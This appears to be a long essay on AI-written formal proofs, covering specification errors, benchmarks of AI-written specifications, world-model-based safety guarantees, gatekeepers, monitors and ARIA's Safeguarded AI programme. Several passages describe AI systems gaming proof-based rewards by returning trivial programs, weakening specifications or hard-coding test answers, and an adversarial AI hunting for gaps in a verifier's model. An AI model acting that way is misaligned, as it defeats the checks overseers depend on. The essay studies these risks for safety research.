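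A better prover would help only indirectly with defining deception. Once someone proposes a formal definition of non-deceptive behaviour, the prover could quickly work out what follows from it and search for models that satisfy it but still deceive people. People would still have to recognise those cases as deception, which is the judgement the definition was supposed to capture.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful networks directly, and could instead run only verified programs that the networks write. This works when ordinary code can do the job, as in the motor controller or the permission gate. But nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that holds an open-ended conversation or carries out a research project, so people still have to run the network itself for those tasks.

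## Errors in specifications

The last premise in the case for AI provers is that people correctly state the properties they need. A proof checker can't test this, so when an AI system writes the proofs, and often the program too, much of the remaining risk lies in the specification.

### Two clauses that define sorting

Suppose someone wants a verified program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this specification:

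> For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write more fake sorting programs. One repeats the first number of the input until the list is long enough and another returns only zeros, so their outputs are also always in order.

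Some obvious repairs don't work. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but not the zeros. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules out the zeros, but not the repeated first number. Even if every input number must also occur in the output, the specification still allows a program to turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2].

The clause "the output is a rearrangement of the input" works because it requires each number to occur equally often in both. Together with the ordering clause, it allows exactly one output for each list.

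Those two clauses still don't cover everything a user might want. A program could try every rearrangement until it finds one in order, which could take more than 10^18 attempts for 20 numbers. And if the program sorts customer records by date, two records with the same date may come out in either order.

### Five kinds of error

A theorem can be true only because no case satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI model had to translate into Lean the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. A contradictory precondition has the same effect on a theorem about software. If the specification of the clamp function required both lo ≤ hi and hi < lo, every program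 would meet it.

Other specifications cover the right cases but are too weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests AI-written specifications of programming puzzles, includes a puzzle about pairing numbers so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification requires only that the two not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

Sometimes a specification omits a property. The theorems about lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib, cover compression and decompression, but none covers the part that opens ZIP archives. Similarly, the specification for the permission gate from an earlier section has no clause about where information goes.

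A specification may also rest on a wrong machine model. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the Lean runtime reserves as much memory as a program requests. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it computed the sum modulo 2^64. With n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program received 23 bytes and could write far beyond them. (Models of the world outside the computer can go wrong in more ways, which the next section discusses.)

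Finally, the formula may not express what people meant. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a verified implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The specification packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The program met its specification, and the prover accepted every proof obligation.

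A specification can also be too strong and reject correct outputs. This usually wastes time but does less harm, because the proof of a correct program then fails and someone has to find out why.

### Why it matters who writes the program

A human programmer given only the ordering clause will almost certainly still write a program that sorts, because the programmer knows what sorting is for. Any bugs will be accidental, and the specification will allow only some of them.

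Training an AI system on accepted proofs, by contrast, favours the program that returns an empty list once the model happens to produce it. That program and its proof take one line each. Under the training method described earlier, an accepted proof for a real sorting program earns the same reward, but the proof is longer and more likely to fail.

The risk grows if the system that writes the program also writes the specification, because weakening the specification may be easier than fixing the program. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications and programs, and guarded against both problems. Programs that hard-coded the test answers received no reward. Specifications that only restated an algorithm received less reward than ones that failed some tests. The researchers also stopped counting tests that would pass whatever the model wrote.

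### Bugs in verified systems

Specification errors also occurred in verified systems written entirely by people. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three of these, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which run across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

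*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes researchers who found bugs in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

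The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention that a specification can get wrong whether the system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's software sends a bank's server an order to transfer $100, the confirmation gets lost, and the software sends the order again. If the specification doesn't cover repeated messages, a verified server may transfer the money twice.

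Tests of the verified compiler CompCert had a similar result. The test generator Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts, but it did find bugs in the unverified parts, and some of these bugs made CompCert silently produce wrong code. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a blog post, quotes the Csmith researchers as saying that every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, which optimise the program, but that they found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time.

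The fuzz tests of lean-zip mentioned earlier are comparable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher set a Claude agent to attack the code. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million runs, and also handcrafted 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

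It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found the overflow in the Lean runtime and a crash in the unverified archive reader. The same kind of 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either. The file's header gives an enormous size, and the archive reader tries to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file, as the ordinary unzip program does.

In all these studies, the proofs held up well where they applied, and the bugs they found were in what people had left out, assumed or misstated. However, testing can't show that the verified parts have no bugs.

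### How well AI writes specifications

AI systems increasingly write specifications as well as proofs. The benchmark VERINA, which has 189 short programming tasks, measures how well they do it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each task comes with a set T⁺ of correct input-output pairs and a set T⁻ of incorrect ones. A specification Q passes if

Q(x, y) is true for every pair in T⁺ and false for every pair in T⁻.

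Wang and colleagues report how often models passed on their first attempt:

| Model | Description only | Description and example tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 7% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after AuXSpec training | 85% | 92% |

AI has done better at writing proofs than specifications. When people supplied VERINA's specifications and programs, CoCo-Prover used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to prove every program correct. The same model wrote an acceptable specification only about half the time. The comparison is uneven, because CoCo-Prover could try again after every rejected proof. But a specification writer usually can't do that, because no checker can detect that it has misunderstood the task.

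The scores are also too high. VERINA has an average of only 13 incorrect outputs per task, and many are easy to reject. Bai and colleagues had AI models write programs designed to exploit weaknesses in specifications, and collected the incorrect outputs that the specifications accepted. This raised the average to 1,114 per task. GPT-5.5's score then fell from 69% to 44%, while its score for writing programs fell only from 97% to 86%. The models in the table would probably also score lower on the harder tests.

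Human experts also make mistakes when they write specifications. The benchmark CLEVER has 161 tasks, each with a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit these specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings.

Most of the errors were slips in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, the author wrote "and" where "if … then" was needed. Suppose a program should copy all the even numbers from a list. The right clause is "for every x in the list, if x is even then x is in the output". With "and", the clause becomes "every x in the list is even and is in the output", which no program can satisfy if the list contains an odd number. In 12 other tasks, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the author intended. In another 21, the author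 misinterpreted the task's description.

The AI-written specifications looked better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an acceptable one for 91% of the tasks in the first round and for 98.8% in at least one of three rounds. Nearly all of its few mistakes were missing constraints. These rates depend on the agents' own judgement, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. The tasks are single functions with short descriptions, and a specification for a permission system or a model server would be much harder to get right.

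The audit also shows that an accepted proof is weak evidence that its specification is correct. Claude proved programs correct on 34 of the 81 tasks marked as flawed in the audit (one had a faulty helper definition instead of a faulty specification). This happened more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

### A hundred clauses

Small error rates add up in a long specification. If each of 100 clauses is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all are right is

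0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If errors are independent, a specification of 100 clauses has a 95% chance of being entirely correct only if at most about one clause in 2,000 is wrong. The proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 trusted lines. At one error per 10,000 lines, the chance that all of them are correct would be about 7%.

Review works better when reviewers notice different errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lowers the error rate per clause from 1% to 0.2%, which raises the chance that all 100 clauses are right to 82%. A second, equally skilled reviewer raises it to 96% if the two work independently, but it stays at 82% if the second overlooks the same errors as the first.

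Real errors aren't independent, and many are found when a proof fails. But a 1% error rate isn't pessimistic. An expert reviewed 300 of the problems for which Wang and colleagues had generated specifications and programs. All 300 had passed every test and a review by several AI judges, but 22 (7%) needed corrections.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

OpenAI recently proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object that the Lean proof differs from the written one, and so doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

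One difference is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where N is a kind of derivative, F is known and φ is the solution. The lemma bounds φ and its first m derivatives. The bound in the written version needs m + 4 derivatives of F, but the one in the closest Lean version needs m + 5.

The written proof and the Lean proof both split F into waves of different frequencies k and add up the contributions. The written proof shows that the contributions shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻³, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative of F. Either power makes the sum finite. The main theorem still follows from the weaker Lean lemma because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, but the Lean code doesn't confirm the lemma as written.

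The other difference is larger. Both proofs have to bound a term involving pressure to show that two solutions are the same, but the Lean proof uses a different argument, and its bound also depends on the size of the gradient of the difference between the solutions.

In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The statement is true and Lean accepts any valid proof of it, so checking the translation would not reveal the error in the original proof.

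Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues do.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes dividing a written proof into segments and formalising each one separately. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes giving each written lemma its own formal counterpart, so that readers can compare them by name. Neither method can guarantee a faithful translation, but both would make differences between the written and formal versions easier to find.

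Software users are less exposed to this problem, because they need the theorem about the program to be true and rarely care how it is proved. The problem could still matter if engineers relied on an intermediate claim. For example, a design document might list 4 kilobytes as a sufficient buffer size when the formal lemma covers only buffers of 5 kilobytes or more. The theorem about the current program could still be valid, but an engineer who used the document to build something else could introduce a bug.

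### Ways to check a specification

The most direct way to check a specification is to run it on examples. Official test values for the larger versions of FrodoKEM exposed the encoding error, but those for the smallest version did not, because the specification was correct for that version.

Some specifications can't be run. "No larger number divides both a and b" covers infinitely many numbers, so a computer can't simply try them all. Wang and colleagues solve this by pairing the original postcondition Q with a program E that returns true or false, and proving that for every valid input x and every output y,

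Q(x, y) holds exactly when E(x, y) = true.

They can then run E on as many tests as they like. Trying to prove this equivalence also exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the AI judges.

A specification should also reject programs known to be bad, which can be tested by checking that it rejects their wrong outputs. Bai and colleagues collected seven fake sorting programs, six of which give a wrong output for the list [0, −1, −2, −3, −4]. The seventh reverses its input, which sorts this list correctly, so catching it takes another list, such as [1, 3, 2]. Google DeepMind followed the same principle when it tested its Signal specifications on old, vulnerable versions.

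This check is only as good as its collection of bad programs. Shuvendu Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Even so, automatic checks can beat careful reading. In one evaluation Lahiri describes, they found five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed.

*KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for Rust code, uses a simple test to detect vacuously true theorems. It adds the impossible postcondition "false" and runs the verifier again. Verification should then fail. If it still succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other, and in that case the original success is not evidence that the code is correct.

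People can also check a specification by trying to prove consequences they expect it to have. Any program that meets the full sorting specification must return a list as long as its input, with the input's smallest number first. Someone who had written only the ordering clause would fail to prove either of these, and would notice the gap. AI provers make this check easy, because a person only has to write the expected consequences. But some consequences wouldn't reveal the gap. "The first number is no larger than the last" follows from the ordering clause alone, so someone could prove it even with the other clause missing.

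Another option is to have someone else write a second specification and prove that the two are equivalent. A failed proof can reveal an error in either specification, or an ambiguous description. Sosso and colleagues found 13 ambiguous descriptions in CLEVER. In those cases, someone has to decide which meaning the users need.

An equivalence proof can't detect an error that both specifications share. In nine of the errors that the expert found in the AuXSpec problems, both versions of the postcondition encoded the same misunderstanding. Two specifications may also be equivalent only because no program can satisfy either one, as Claude showed by accident on two flawed CLEVER tasks. Having different authors, or at least different models, write the two specifications should make shared mistakes less common. AI judges help only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a finding that such judges missed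 a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI models wrote for Verus.

The last remedy is to shrink the part that people have to read. Keles considers proofs about compiled programs a great example, since they remove the compiler and the programming language from that part. But Keles adds that the trusted part is still huge, because it includes models of the processor and of Linux processes.

Formal models of a program also need checking. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of the code that keeps the etcd database's servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the method etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Nearly all the formal models written by leading AI systems had correct syntax, but they matched the real code only about 46% of the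 time.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a conventional program translate the code into the model by fixed rules. A bug in a rule then needs fixing only once, whereas an AI translator can make a new mistake each time. If the model can be run, engineers can also test it and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

### What a flawed specification still rules out

Keles wants people to name the proved property and the program it concerns instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". De Moura, for example, has presented lean-zip as a case in which an AI "proved the code correct", but the theorem on the same slide establishes only that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

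Keles also argues that reputation and peer review no longer provide enough protection. Experts spent years examining seL4 and CompCert, and other researchers built on them. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, and nobody can give all of it the same attention. Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, similarly complain about proofs whose models and specifications nobody has reviewed.

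Some software may never have a complete specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine should do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat. Much of what people want from an AI assistant is harder to define, like the comfort of a seat.

A proof can be useful even if its specification is imperfect, which is the best reply to these critics. If 99 of 100 clauses are right, the program has those 99 properties for every input that the theorem covers. With a 1% error rate per clause, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%, but the expected number of correct clauses is 99. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and CompCert didn't have the optimisation bugs that other compilers had. These results are evidence that incomplete specifications can rule out whole classes of bug.

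This reply is weaker when an AI system writes the program, because an optimising system may look for the one wrong clause. Its strength also depends on the kind of error. A missing clause leaves the others intact, but a contradictory precondition makes them all meaningless, and a wrong machine model can do nearly as much damage. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the assumptions and the definitions that many clauses share.

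## Safety guarantees that depend on a model of the world

Some people in AI safety want to prove how an AI system affects rivers, power grids and human bodies, as well as what a program computes. Proofs about these physical effects need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world outside the computer. AI provers can make the proofs easier to produce, but most of the disagreement about this approach is over whether anyone can write a good enough world model.

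### Three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the best-known framework for such proofs. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. A guarantee has three parts:

- The world model gives the possible next states of the world for each state and action, with probabilities where people know them.
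- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

The conclusion has this form:

> In every world that the model allows, the probability that the system causes the specified harm within n steps is at most δ.

If δ is 0, this is an ordinary proof that the harm never happens. The AI system can remain a black box, because its proposed actions go ahead only if they pass the verifier. ARIA (2024) called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" and wanted to use it to keep AI agents within agreed limits in jobs such as balancing an electricity grid.

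Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have audited, or proven simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | A panel of people judges the system | Formulas that cover all the relevant harms |
| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A proof that bounds the chance of harm |

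The paper proposing the framework argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. The paper also cites the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

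Their proposed uses range from translating C code into Rust to stabilising the Earth's climate. In the code translation, the "world" is little more than the program's inputs and possible attackers.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank is 100 cm deep, and an AI system decides each minute how much water to pump in. Let h be the water level, u the rise caused by the pump, w the rise caused by an inlet pipe that nobody controls, and d the fall caused by the drain. A minute later, the level is

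h′ = h + u + w − d.

The specification is that h never exceeds 100. The world model assumes that the sensor's reading m is within 1 cm of h, the pump adds exactly the commanded amount u, w is at most 2, and d is at least 2 unless the tank runs dry.

A small program stands between the AI and the pump, much like the permission gate described earlier. It allows u only if m + 1 + u ≤ 100, and otherwise switches the pump off for that minute. The invariant is h ≤ 100, and there are two cases:

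- If the program allows u, then h ≤ m + 1, so h′ ≤ m + 1 + u + 2 − 2 ≤ 100.
- If it switches the pump off, then h′ ≤ h + 0 + 2 − 2 = h ≤ 100.

A tank that starts below the limit therefore stays below it, whatever the AI requests.

Now suppose that leaves block half the drain, so that d is only 1. The second case becomes h′ ≤ h + 0 + 2 − 1 = h + 1. A tank at 99 cm can now overflow in the second minute, even with the pump off. The proof is still valid and Lean would still accept it, but its assumption that d ≥ 2 is false. The other terms can fail too:

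| Term | Assumption | How the plant could differ |
|---|---|---|
| m | The reading is within 1 cm | The sensor sticks |
| u | The pump adds what the program allowed | A valve leaks when closed |
| w | The inlet adds at most 2 cm a minute | A storm fills the pipe |
| d | The drain removes at least 2 cm a minute | Leaves block the drain |

The model also describes the level only once a minute. Between those times, the level can briefly reach 102 cm if the pump and the inlet deliver their water before the drain has removed any. The specification doesn't cover where the drained water goes, so a controller that flooded the street below would satisfy it.

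### How sensitive the bounds are

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For the tank, with one step a minute and ε = one in a million, this guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. A 99% chance requires ε to be at most about one in 52 million, or roughly one model failure per century. The formula is conservative because it counts every model failure as an overflow. But ε has to come from records of storms and blocked drains, or from somebody's judgement, because the proof doesn't supply it.

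The model can also include probabilities. One way to prove a bound on the chance of harm in such a model is to find a supermartingale certificate, a function V of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average does not increase from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the value of V at the start. As with other proofs, an untrusted AI can supply V, because a separate program can check these conditions. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes research on these certificates, and Ammann wants to train neural networks to act as certificates for systems too complicated for people to write certificates by hand.

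As an example, suppose that the tank's level rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 cm with probability 2/3. Then V = 2^(h − 100) works, because V is 1 at the brim and its average after one step is

(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V.

Starting from 80 cm, the chance that the tank fills up before it runs dry is at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million. But if the true probability of a rise is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance is about one in 3,300, and if the probability is 0.5, the chance is 80%. A modest error in one estimate can therefore make a proven bound of one in a million wrong by a factor of hundreds.

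For complicated systems, engineers may have to train the world model on data. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions do not make such a model safe to rely on. A learned model of the tank could be accurate in dry weather but fail in a storm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that verifiers can analyse, and cites work on learning models with a measurable error. Measuring the error would help to estimate ε, but only for conditions similar to those of the measurement.

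### The case against the framework

Andrew Dickson, one of the framework's most detailed critics, argues from three premises:

1. Proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't provide such rules for the real systems that matter.
2. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody has for a human body or a society.
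3. Against the worst threats, only near-certainty is worth much. A DNA synthesiser that makes a pathogen in 1% of attempts is little protection against someone who can keep trying.

Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI will not arrive soon. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check its landing software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

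Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe in a world model only moves the original problem "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen. In the tank example, an engineer who asked "what if the drain clogs?" would find the flaw without proving anything.

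The objection is fair for the tank, but proofs and threat modelling reveal different things. The proof shows that the four assumptions are enough to prevent an overflow in the model, which a list of threats can't show. Threat modelling can find problems that the model has no terms for, such as a lorry hitting the tank. The choice between them depends partly on cost, so cheaper proofs weaken the objection somewhat, but they don't reduce the work of comparing the model with the plant.

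Hatfield-Dodds has also complained that advocates of the framework discuss simple, closed domains when they argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. This objection is harder to answer, because a guarantee for a water tank, or even for a power grid, is little evidence that one is feasible for an AI system that can write to anyone on the internet.

### Replies from the framework's authors

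Omohundro replies to Dickson's first premise that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events. Even if that is right, nobody can use particle physics to calculate how quickly leaves will block a drain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building models from the laws of physics would require immense computation. In practice, engineers rely on simpler models fitted to measurements, and those models can be wrong outside the range of the data.

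The more useful reply is that a model can be true without being precise. A conservative over-approximation allows everything that can happen, and perhaps much that can't. The tank's model, for example, only requires the inflow to be between 0 and 2 cm a minute, and the proof covers every value in that range. This answers much of Dickson's second premise, because the prover needs bounds on the data instead of exact values. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

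Wider ranges make the model more likely to be true but the proof harder to find. If the model allows for a completely blocked drain, the level can rise by 2 cm a minute with the pump off. Then no pump controller can keep the tank safe forever, and the most anyone can prove is that a tank at 80 cm won't overflow for ten minutes. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a model that allowed for everything a person might do after reading a reply would include terrible things, and hardly any reply could be proved safe.

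Ammann, another of the framework's authors, accepts this limit. In a reply to critics, she wrote that the approach suits scientifically well-understood domains that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. She argued that many narrow guarantees could still protect critical infrastructure and so reduce the damage a hostile AI or its users could do.

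Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, instead of verifying the ones they already have. In the tank, they could install an overflow pipe at 95 cm that carries more water than the pump and the inlet can supply together. The proof would no longer depend on the sensor, the control program or the drain. It would still assume that nobody blocks the overflow pipe, but an inspector can check that more easily than a long list of assumptions.

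Two more general replies are weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Good threat modelling does that too. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker's model only has to support one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan that might. The attacker's model could also be inside a neural network, in a form no verifier could use.

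### Monitors and backup controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs, and a backup controller that takes over if the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but thinks it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That objection seems too strong, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if a monitor checks them.

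In the tank, the model implies that the level never rises while the pump is off. Each reading may be off by 1 cm, so a measured rise of more than 2 cm between two readings proves that the model is wrong. If the drain is completely blocked and the inlet adds 2 cm a minute, the monitor is certain to detect the error after three minutes, when the true level has risen by 6 cm. The control program must therefore keep at least 6 cm in reserve, plus whatever the backup needs to stop the inflow.

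The backup also makes the main controller easier to verify. In a design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to prove that, over the next step or two, the AI will keep the system in states from which the backup can recover, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. But the backup needs its own proof and assumptions, because even switching off can be dangerous, for instance when a self-driving car is on a motorway.

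### The dispute over DNA synthesisers

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers should work only if given a proof that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body is.

Omohundro replied that the plan was for a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then only have to cover software and tamper-resistant hardware, which is much easier than proving claims about biology. But the board would still have to judge the biology, including what customers could make by combining approved sequences, and researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

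Ammann outlined a more ambitious check, which would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with the proteins on the surface of human cells. If none could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect people. The check over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. It would require reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it would not cover other routes to harm, such as toxins. Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for current technology.

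Both replies therefore answer the objection by proving something narrower than "safe for humans". The list could be practical with today's methods, but the protein check depends mainly on advances in biology.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original aims were to show gatekeepers working in safety-critical domains such as energy and clinical trials, and to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

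In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The original plan had also assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. According to Ammann's programme page, progress in AI has proved that assumption wrong. ARIA made cybersecurity the priority and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects continue.

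In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and the firewall would protect those connections. Verifying it would require a model of networks and attackers, but not of how electricity or water flows.

Physical systems are a later goal, for which engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. For climate, epidemics and the economy, the thesis makes a more cautious suggestion, which is to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Finding contradictions in a climate model would be useful, but a consistent model can still make false predictions.

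The programme's results on physical systems are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. The team has made progress on world models but has not yet produced a guarantee about a working supply chain.

On the software side, Ammann's programme is inviting teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. These attacks could test the assumptions as well as the code, which is close to what Hatfield-Dodds wants. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it had chosen from its first call for proposals.

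### What cheaper proofs changed

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of verifying software. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Both expectations have held up well, as the proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries show. This makes the case for verifying the software that protects infrastructure much stronger.

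But those proofs are about programs, where a machine model can describe almost everything that matters. They are little evidence against Dickson, who never doubted that proofs about software were possible. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity also fits the critics' view that formal methods work best on software, but it is only weak evidence, because ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to model physical systems.

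Better provers can still help with world models by showing which assumptions matter. A prover could try the tank proof with each assumption weakened and show that the drain only has to remove as much water as the inlet adds, rather than 2 cm a minute. An engineer could then measure the difference between inflow and outflow directly. Before anyone builds the plant, a prover can also quickly show that a model is too broad for any controller to be safe.

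Omohundro argues that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds has a formal proof. But the theorem covers only statements that follow from a given set of axioms. The disagreement is about whether people can write axioms that are true of a tank, a virus or a city.

### What a better prover cannot settle

Even a perfect prover would leave these disagreements open:

- **Whether the assumptions are true.** Someone has to measure the drain, and keep measuring it as the plant ages.
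- **How likely rare failures are.** A bound that depends on one model failure per century needs evidence that few plants have records long enough to supply.
- **What counts as harm, and how much risk is acceptable.** Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide this collectively. A prover can work out the consequences of a proposed limit, but people have to choose the limit.
- **How much useful work fits into well-understood domains.** Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at many tasks, and so wants research on the risks that remain.
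- **Whether people will use the safeguards.** Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying it out. A proof about a gatekeeper doesn't stop someone from running the same model without one.
- **Whether a model can withstand an intelligent adversary.** Leaves don't look for the weakest drain, but a hostile AI might look for the one situation its designers left out, so past failure rates may say little about future ones.
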